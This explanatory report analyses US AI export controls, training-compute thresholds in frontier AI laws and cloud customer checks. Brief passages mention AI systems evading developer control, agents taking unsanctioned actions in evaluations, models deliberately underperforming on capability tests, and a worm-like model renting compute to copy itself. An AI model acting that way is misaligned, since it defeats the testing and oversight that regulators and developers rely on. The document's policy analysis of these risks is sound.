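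But the allocation did not really limit how much compute a country could host, because it excluded low-volume purchases and the chips of approved companies. Low-volume purchases by thirty unrelated buyers could have exceeded the whole three-year amount in a single year. Approved companies had their own limits. A company with universal approval had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in the United States and the eighteen allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. If it was American, it also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

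An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries and up to 70,000 in any one of them. The last figure is larger than a national allocation. The limits mainly determined who would own the chips in a country such as Malaysia, and how that country's share compared with America's.

### Control of model weights

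The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more, since anyone who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere. The Bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Gupta and Reddie later criticised using compute this way.

The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which meant nearly all advanced models. Gibson Dunn doubted that this would work in practice, because it was unclear whether foreign developers would know that the control applied to them or would ask the US government for permission to move their own models.

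Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could store controlled weights in middle-group countries if the site was secure enough. Officials would, by default, refuse applications from companies based anywhere else. An approved cloud company also needed the Bureau's agreement to train a controlled model for an outside customer. Without that agreement, a Polish developer could not have rented an approved American company's chips for such a project, whether in Warsaw or Frankfurt.

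Two exemptions narrowed the control. It did not apply to open-weight models, and it did not apply to closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, even if their training had exceeded 10^26 operations. Whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model, the training-compute threshold could therefore rise to match. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, no existing model met the threshold when the rule came out.

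Approved companies also had to meet security conditions. An independent assessor would check their data centres every year against the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or alarms with a response within fifteen minutes. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave any system connected to controlled weights, to prevent thieves from secretly copying the weights. They also had to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and report the number and location of their own chips twice a year.

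### The official reasons

The official case for the rule mostly concerned misuse. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau warned that better models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes how a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice, allowing people without expert training to design and produce weapons cheaply.

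Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a different reason in the same press release. He said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries", while spreading American AI around the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise called it essential not to move the technology offshore, and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". These reasons are structural because they concern the distribution of power between countries, and they would apply even if terrorists never used AI.

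Officials did not cite accident risk as a reason for the rule. Neither the Bureau's announcement nor the preamble's opening account of the dangers mentions loss of control over an AI system, and none of the conditions for approved companies deals with it. Those conditions would have made models harder to steal but, like the controls on China, they required no safety testing. An approved company could have trained a badly misaligned model and still complied with the rule, as long as it did so in a permitted country and met the security requirements.

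The rule might still have reduced accidents indirectly. If only a few countries host frontier training, a government that later wants safety rules has fewer others to persuade. Someone worried about misalignment could reasonably have supported the rule for that reason, but the benefit would have depended on future legislation.

### Misuse and the open-weight exemption

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with a policy whose main purpose was to stop malicious actors from obtaining dangerous models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. A developer would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one company in Switzerland, but not to post the same weights online for everyone, including users in embargoed countries. The security conditions ended with a clause stating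 that they did not prevent the intentional publication of weights.

This also gave developers an odd incentive to publish their models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called open-source development an "escape hatch" for middle-group countries. If they trained an advanced model on chips subject to American controls, publishing it would release it from the controls on weights.

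The exemption for weaker closed models makes more sense. Nobody has much reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download, so requiring a licence would burden developers without denying anyone a capability. But the exemption also ties the threshold to the best published model, whatever that model can do. If a developer had released an open-weight model that gave real help with biological weapons, the Bureau would have stopped controlling closed models of equal or lower ability. The definition applied regardless of who published the model, so a Chinese company could have loosened American export controls by releasing a good enough one.

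The rule expressly let approved companies sell outsiders access to controlled models over the internet, and rent out chips for running them, unless the United States introduced equivalent restrictions at home. There is a good reason for this, because a developer that keeps the weights can monitor its customers, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas a thief who has the weights can use the model without any of these controls. Keeping the weights secure therefore protects whatever other safeguards the developer has, but does not ensure that it has any.

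The low-volume exception was also generous relative to the computing power needed for misuse. Defense One (2025) described its purpose as speeding up shipments to universities, medical institutions and research organisations. At their theoretical 16-bit peak, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to perform 10^26 operations, so a small buyer could not realistically have trained a model above the threshold, but it could easily have run or adapted an existing one. In two years, a middle-group company could have bought, without a licence, a more powerful cluster than the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

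The rule was therefore a poor defence against a small group that wanted help with a pathogen. Such a group would use an open-weight model or try to get around a commercial model's safeguards, and the rule affected neither route. It was better suited to countering a hostile state that wanted to steal a frontier model or assemble a large cluster through shell companies. Either act counts as misuse if the state then uses AI for weapons or repression, but such a state is a very different malicious actor from the amateurs described in the preamble.

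### Caps on friendly countries

The caps show that the structural reason influenced the rule's design. Concern about smuggling explains part of the treatment of the middle group, since a country with fewer chips has fewer that can be smuggled out. It does not explain why a company with national approval still faced a cap. That company would already have met the security conditions, opened its records to inspection, given the Bureau a list of its customers, and explained how it could prove that its chips had not left the country.

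The level of the ceiling suggests that the Bureau aimed to keep companies a roughly constant distance behind the frontier, rather than to keep a particular capability out of their reach. According to Gibson Dunn, the Bureau set the ceiling about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require. Nationally approved companies could have the equivalent of 60,000 H100s by mid-2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026. The Bureau planned to let the limit rise eightfold in two years, whereas a limit meant to block a particular capability should have stayed the same, or fallen as training methods improved.

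*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau's answers to common questions, says the allocations were meant to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". By that standard, a model that was too dangerous to spread in 2025 could be acceptable in 2026 because a better one existed by then.

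As a remedy for structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, the rule had much the same weakness as the controls on China. Keeping frontier training in nineteen places might have eased some competitive pressure, because fewer governments would have been in the race and most would have been allies. But American developers, already ahead of almost everyone, could build as much as they liked at home, so the clearest structural effect would have been to preserve the American lead.

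The caps could also have created new competitors. CSIS warned that middle-group countries might come to see dependence on Washington as a risk to reduce, much as Western governments talk about "de-risking" from China. It expected a gradual shift towards AI systems that were good enough and outside American control, rather than open rebellion. In the short run, those countries had few other chip suppliers, since Huawei had little output to spare. The shift was more likely to begin with open-weight models, which they could adopt even if China could not supply them with chips.

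### Supporters and critics

Industry opposed the rule before it was published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and that EU officials feared losing access to chips. NVIDIA, which stood to lose sales in most of the world, called the rule misguided. The European Commission said that the United States should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Its particular grievance was that only ten of the EU's twenty-seven member states were among the favoured allies. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group even though they share a single market with Germany and Spain.

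Anthropic was the best-known supporter of the rule among AI developers. In its submission to the Commerce Department, it backed the rule but asked for more enforcement funding and a lower limit on purchases without a licence, since smugglers could keep each purchase under 1,700 chips. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

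The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted a simpler rule with similar aims. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommended steering the distribution of American compute to preserve the US lead, and securing important models stored abroad. It also recommended that importing countries, including allies, should uphold American export controls or face strict limits. IAPS acknowledged that overly broad or complex rules could damage legitimate trade and international cooperation.

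Critics and supporters of the rule mostly agreed that the United States should stay ahead in AI, but disagreed about whether rationing chips would help. If other countries have no good alternative to American chips, Washington can attach conditions to access. But the more conditions it attaches, the more those countries will spend on finding an alternative. The rule's supporters were probably right that other countries lacked a good alternative in 2025. Nobody can say how far the rule would have pushed them to develop one, because it was never enforced.

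### Rescission in two steps

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had begun to rescind the rule, and the Bureau told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would "stymie American innovation", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It promised a much simpler replacement that would ensure American dominance in AI.

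As Gupta and Reddie noted, this was an argument about burdens, not weapons. The Bureau objected to rationing chips to friendly countries. It did not claim that advanced models were safe to spread, nor did it reject the goal of American leadership; its own term, "dominance", is if anything stronger. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that the Bureau issued guidance the same day on chips used to train AI models, on diversion and on China's own advanced chips. The new administration was still worried about Chinese access, but much less worried about access by friendly countries such as Poland.

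The promised replacement took a long time. The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile the old rule remained in the regulations, where it had moved an earlier licence requirement, covering chips for the foreign operations of companies based in China, to a different part. Exporters asked whether that requirement still applied if the Bureau was ignoring the rule that had moved it. The Bureau said it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June.

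The Bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Most of the new rule concerns foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, but it also abolished the worldwide licence requirement, the national allocations and the control on model weights. The control on model weights was the only part of the Diffusion Rule that applied to models themselves, and the new rule's summary gives no separate argument for removing it.

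Two provisions survived the rescission, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is an exception that lets exporters send chips and related technology to private manufacturers outside the embargoed countries for development, production and storage. The other extends American jurisdiction worldwide over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and any future control would need that jurisdiction.

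The Bureau used this reach immediately. The November rule restored older licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that chips sent there were unusually likely to be diverted. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The Bureau also threatened import restrictions and worse treatment under the export rules for countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

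The new requirement has a much narrower rationale than the old allocations. Under the Diffusion Rule, Singapore and Switzerland had the same allocation because neither was on the list of favoured allies. The new requirement covers Singapore because officials think chips are diverted from there, and it does not cover Switzerland. The new requirement is easier to defend to an ally and to judge by results, since a country that stops the diversion would have a good case for being removed from it.

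The November rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order, but its background section lists familiar dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Officials therefore kept the misuse argument that had first supported the Diffusion Rule, but applied it to a smaller group, mainly companies based in China and other embargoed countries and the places that supply them.

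Some of the preference for "American rails" survived as well. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the shipments, and the 7% limit no longer applies. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence as long as it does not rent too much of the capacity to Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one.

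## Training-compute thresholds in frontier AI law

The Diffusion Rule used 10^26 training operations to decide which models' weights needed an export licence. Several AI safety laws use the same threshold, and the European Union uses 10^25, to decide which models' developers must tell a government or the public how they handle certain dangers. In some places, these developers must also test for the dangers or hire an auditor. The safety laws let developers keep training and selling these models.

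### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

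Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those count in the calculation. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place V3 far above that threshold.

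Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They did not think the details of the calculation mattered much, because the largest training runs were growing so fast. A bigger problem for outsiders is that the leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing parameter and token counts, so outsiders must estimate compute from chips and training time.

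### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold in October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. Companies had to notify the government of planned training, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, quotes the order's description of dangerous models. The description included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "powerful offensive cyber operations", and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". President Trump revoked the order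 in January 2025.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The code of practice that developers can follow to comply is narrower and, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological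 and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, returned to 10^26. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

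- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Crossing the threshold alone triggers fairly modest duties. A developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

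Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. They replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among the incidents that developers must report. Developers have 72 hours to report, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

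Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, was the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits starting in 2028. Auditors check whether a large developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework, but they do not decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

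Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and would fine developers up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it also keeps the 10^26 threshold. Large developers would have to publish a framework and, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), obtain a form of third-party audit. Safety groups objected to the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development, although the draft would put much of what the three states require into federal law.

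| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Notify the government, report on security and red-teaming | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a framework and risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | In force |
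| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Enforceable from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to New York's, plus an annual outside audit | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal draft | 10^26 | Publish a framework, obtain a third-party audit | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

In the three state laws, the duties in the table fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

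These laws mostly leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the three state laws, arguing that because AI changes too quickly for more prescriptive rules, compulsory transparency is the right place to start. *The Frontier Act*, a bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains a stricter standard. It defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone would have to estimate both, which is much harder than checking whether a company has published a document.

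### Misuse and accidents, but little structure

Almost every harm in these laws is either misuse or an accident. Help with weapons and the cyber operations in the executive order are misuse, while a model that evades its developer's control is an accident. California's legislature made the same division when it warned in its findings of "both malicious uses and malfunctions". A single threshold therefore covers both categories, and the same published framework must address them.

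The cyberattack clause is harder to classify. Under California's definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This covers an autonomous system that goes wrong, or one that a criminal releases and leaves unsupervised. Read literally, it does not cover a skilled hacker who directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, so the gap may be unintentional. It would be odd for the federal draft to copy this gap, since LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, reports that Trahan supported that bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

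None of the American laws mentions structural harm. The definition of catastrophic risk in California and Illinois requires a single incident, whereas competitive pressure causes harm through many decisions by many organisations. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, in which AI destabilises nuclear deterrence, would probably fall outside the definition on both grounds. The EU's reference to society as a whole could cover more structural harms, but the four risks in its code of practice cover far fewer.

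Smaller events that add up can also go unreported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of California's and the EU's incident rules by Gomez and colleagues. That comparison found no duty to report near misses and no way of combining related incidents that are each too small to count. This matters for accidents as well. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions nineteen times in ten evaluation runs, some of them against real systems and people. Such a pattern could be an early warning even if nobody was hurt.

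The laws might still ease competitive pressure somewhat, because they apply to all the large developers in a market. The California and New York laws both state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This approach relies on each company to be careful, so it is closer to the remedy for accidents than to the remedy for structural risk. A published framework makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a safety commitment when a competitor pulls ahead. But California lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under enough pressure, several companies could do so one after another, each citing the previous company's change as justification.

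These laws omit other harms because they were never meant to address them. The Center for Data Innovation notes that separate laws cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data by regulating how people use a system. Training compute would be a poor trigger for such laws, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can.

### The biological threshold

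The executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models was the clearest example of a threshold designed to address misuse. The main worry about a model trained on protein sequences is that someone will use it to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Such a model is unlikely to deceive its developers or escape their control, and the public does not rely on it for advice. Because of the misuse risk, the order set the threshold for these models at a thousandth of the one for general models.

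Far more organizations could reach the threshold of 10^23 operations than the threshold of 10^26. A hundred H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about twelve days at their theoretical 16-bit peak. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, on optimistic assumptions. At the same rate, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

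Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense. Researchers had good evidence that general language models improve predictably with more compute, but much less evidence that specialised biological tools do, and data quality matters more for those tools. The tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a useful threshold could cover many small organisations. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model that researchers had estimated to be above the threshold. ESM3, a protein model released that June, was also above it, since its developer reported using about 10^24 operations to train it.

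Neither the EU Act nor the state laws have an equivalent. They cover general-purpose or foundation models, which California defines as "designed for generality of output" and trained on broad data. A specialised biological model would fall outside that definition even if its training used 10^27 operations. Since January 2025, American law has therefore had no compute threshold for biological models, for which the argument from misuse was most specific but the technical case for a threshold was weakest.

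### Does compute track risk?

The general thresholds depend on a chain of correlations between training compute and risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities. Heim and Koessler argued that greater capabilities increase risk in several ways. People can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes. If the model pursues misaligned objectives, it can do more damage. More people and organisations will also use and rely on it, so its failures or biased results can do more harm.

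This explains how one number can serve as a warning of both misuse and accidents. The third route is less certain than the other two, because more capable models may also be more accurate and harder to manipulate. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that nobody had the data to tell which effect was larger. By their account, training compute also doesn't measure most structural risk. They list other factors that affect how dangerous a model is, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and how well society copes with failures. These can change a great deal while the model's training compute stays the same.

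Each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine the required safeguards. They thought cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. They compared this approach to environmental rules in the United States, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller investigation.

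Sara Hooker, who then led the AI developer Cohere's research laboratory, was much more sceptical of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Some small models outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with little extra compute. A fixed threshold may therefore miss dangerous models and soon become obsolete.

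Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real problems but overlooked the thresholds' purpose. A regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they come later, cost more and are easier to manipulate, for instance by a model that deliberately underperforms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt small companies most.

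The reply is convincing as a defence of thresholds for paperwork and testing. A line at 10^26 operations can be a reasonable place to start requiring them even if a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^26. The reply is less convincing on obsolescence, because a threshold also fails if dangerous models fall below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling in training compute every nine months. At that rate, there would be about four doublings from October 2023 to December 2026, and a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would now need about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

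Heim and Koessler expected such gains, but thought they would be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. It is not obvious, though, whether regulators should lower or raise it. Lowering it would keep models with a given level of capability covered, but would also bring in more and more small developers as training becomes cheaper. Raising it would keep attention on the frontier, but would leave out models that were once worrying enough to examine. The better choice depends on whether the law is supposed to detect new dangers first or to keep controlling old ones.

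### Reasoning models

The dispute began shortly before reasoning models became common. These models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, which uses more compute for each answer. Much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. A threshold based mainly on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, can miss the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering.

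Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest general-purpose case they knew of, so including it would create a lot of work for a small difference in the total. This was reasonable in 2024, but in July 2025 xAI said that it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training for its Grok 4 model. If the two stages use equal compute, counting only pre-training gives half the total.

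California and Illinois avoided this problem by also counting compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU's threshold differs from the American ones in what it counts as well as in its size. A recital to the EU's AI Act also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which matters when a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. This technique, distillation, can give the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

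The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder for outsiders to estimate. The formula of six operations per parameter per token assumes that the model learns from every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard many of them. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were, and how many it learned from, and few developers publish any of this.

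Compute used for answering does not count towards any of the thresholds, although it can greatly affect what a model can do. At two operations per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. A reasoning model of the same size that wrote 100,000 tokens before answering would use a hundred times as much, but its training compute would be the same. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different rules, depending on whether the developer used more compute for training or for answering.

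Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is large compared with the gap between the legal thresholds. Even a fivefold gain would make Llama 3.1 405B comparable to a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations, although its official total would still be below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower than regulators otherwise would, to allow for such gains. Transformer suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for generating answers, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It called this last option "a bit of a fudge", since a developer could not be sure whether the law applied until after testing.

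### How many models are above each line

The number of models above the general thresholds has grown quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Grok 3 became the first above 10^26 in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. These figures depend on outside estimates, because developers rarely announce how much compute they used. By the estimates Schwab and colleagues used in July 2026, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

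The American threshold is still 10^26, but its function has changed. In 2023 it was above the training compute of every existing model, so crossing it would have alerted the government to something new. By late 2026 the largest training runs were well above it, and it was becoming a general rule for big developers. The revenue test in the state laws keeps the heavier duties from spreading to small companies, but it also lets a start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue avoid them.

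Some critics would rely on the developer's size even more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies, much as financial regulators supervise banks, instead of regulating individual models. This would cover a company's internal research and any new training methods, regardless of how much compute it used. The Center for Data Innovation would rather have a federal agency write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, treats California's law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. It warns that the state will also have to deal with AI that automates AI research, where the most consequential use of a model might come before its release.

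The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, and the Act directs it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Compute meets all these criteria well, unlike a test of dangerous capabilities, so the department may find it easier to change the compute threshold than to replace compute as the measure.

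## Customer checks by cloud providers and controls on remote access

Laws with compute thresholds mostly rely on developers to report their own training runs. But many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which charge for each chip by the hour and so have their own records of how much each customer used. Since 2021, officials and researchers in the United States have proposed several ways to use these records. They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) duty from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are before serving them. The first proposal targeted hackers, and the next ones developers of frontier models. The rule that finally took effect, in November 2026, targets Chinese companies.

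### From hackers to frontier developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order targets "foreign malicious cyber actors" who use American infrastructure as a service, meaning servers and storage rented over the internet. A foreign hacker who rents a server in Virginia can make an attack look like domestic traffic and abandon the server before investigators trace it.

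The order directed the Commerce Department to make American providers identify their foreign customers and keep records on them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers*. It also directed the department to work with other agencies on restrictions against foreign places and people that used American servers for attacks. These measures did not concern AI, and the amount of computing power did not matter, since even a very cheap server can send fraudulent emails or control a network of hacked machines.

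*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American providers run checks only on customers whose total compute use approached that of a frontier model. It suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount used for GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. A provider would verify the company and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), ask what the compute was for, and report any customer that matched the government's list of warning signs. These might include money of unclear origin or a request for far more compute than the best existing models had needed.

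The government would learn of sudden advances in AI earlier, and could later make safety practices a condition of access. Egan and Heim also mentioned an accident risk in which an AI model behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute to copy itself. If providers served only verified legal entities, it would be harder for such a model to rent a server. But a single copy of a model needs few chips, so the checks would have to cover customers far below the threshold Egan and Heim proposed.

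In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud providers identify their foreign customers, as Trump's order required, and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. The rule did not cover American customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommended extending it to them, because an American developer could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

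The department appears never to have finalised the proposal. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the legal basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order and a national emergency over cyberattacks. A presidential message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13* described that emergency as continuing. Nearly six years after Trump first ordered the checks, American cloud companies still seem to have no general duty to carry them out.

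Congress was worried about Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clear authority over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22, Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reported in January. The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December, and the Bureau went ahead with a rule under its existing powers.

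### Small accounts and large ones

Cloud providers would have to check many small accounts to deter misuse, but only a few very large ones to reveal frontier training. For example, eight H100s are enough to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in 8-bit format. A criminal group abroad that rented them from an American provider for 30 days could remove the model's safeguards and use it to write malware without any AI company seeing the requests.

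Even if the chips ran at their 16-bit peak all month, they would perform only about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of 10^26. A provider following the 2021 order would have to ask who the group was. The group would then have to use false documents or go elsewhere, and if it went ahead, investigators would have a record to start from. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would have no reason to ask. By contrast, a respectable foreign start-up that rented 20,000 H100s for two months would pass any identity check, and the government would learn of its training run only if the provider had to report large jobs.

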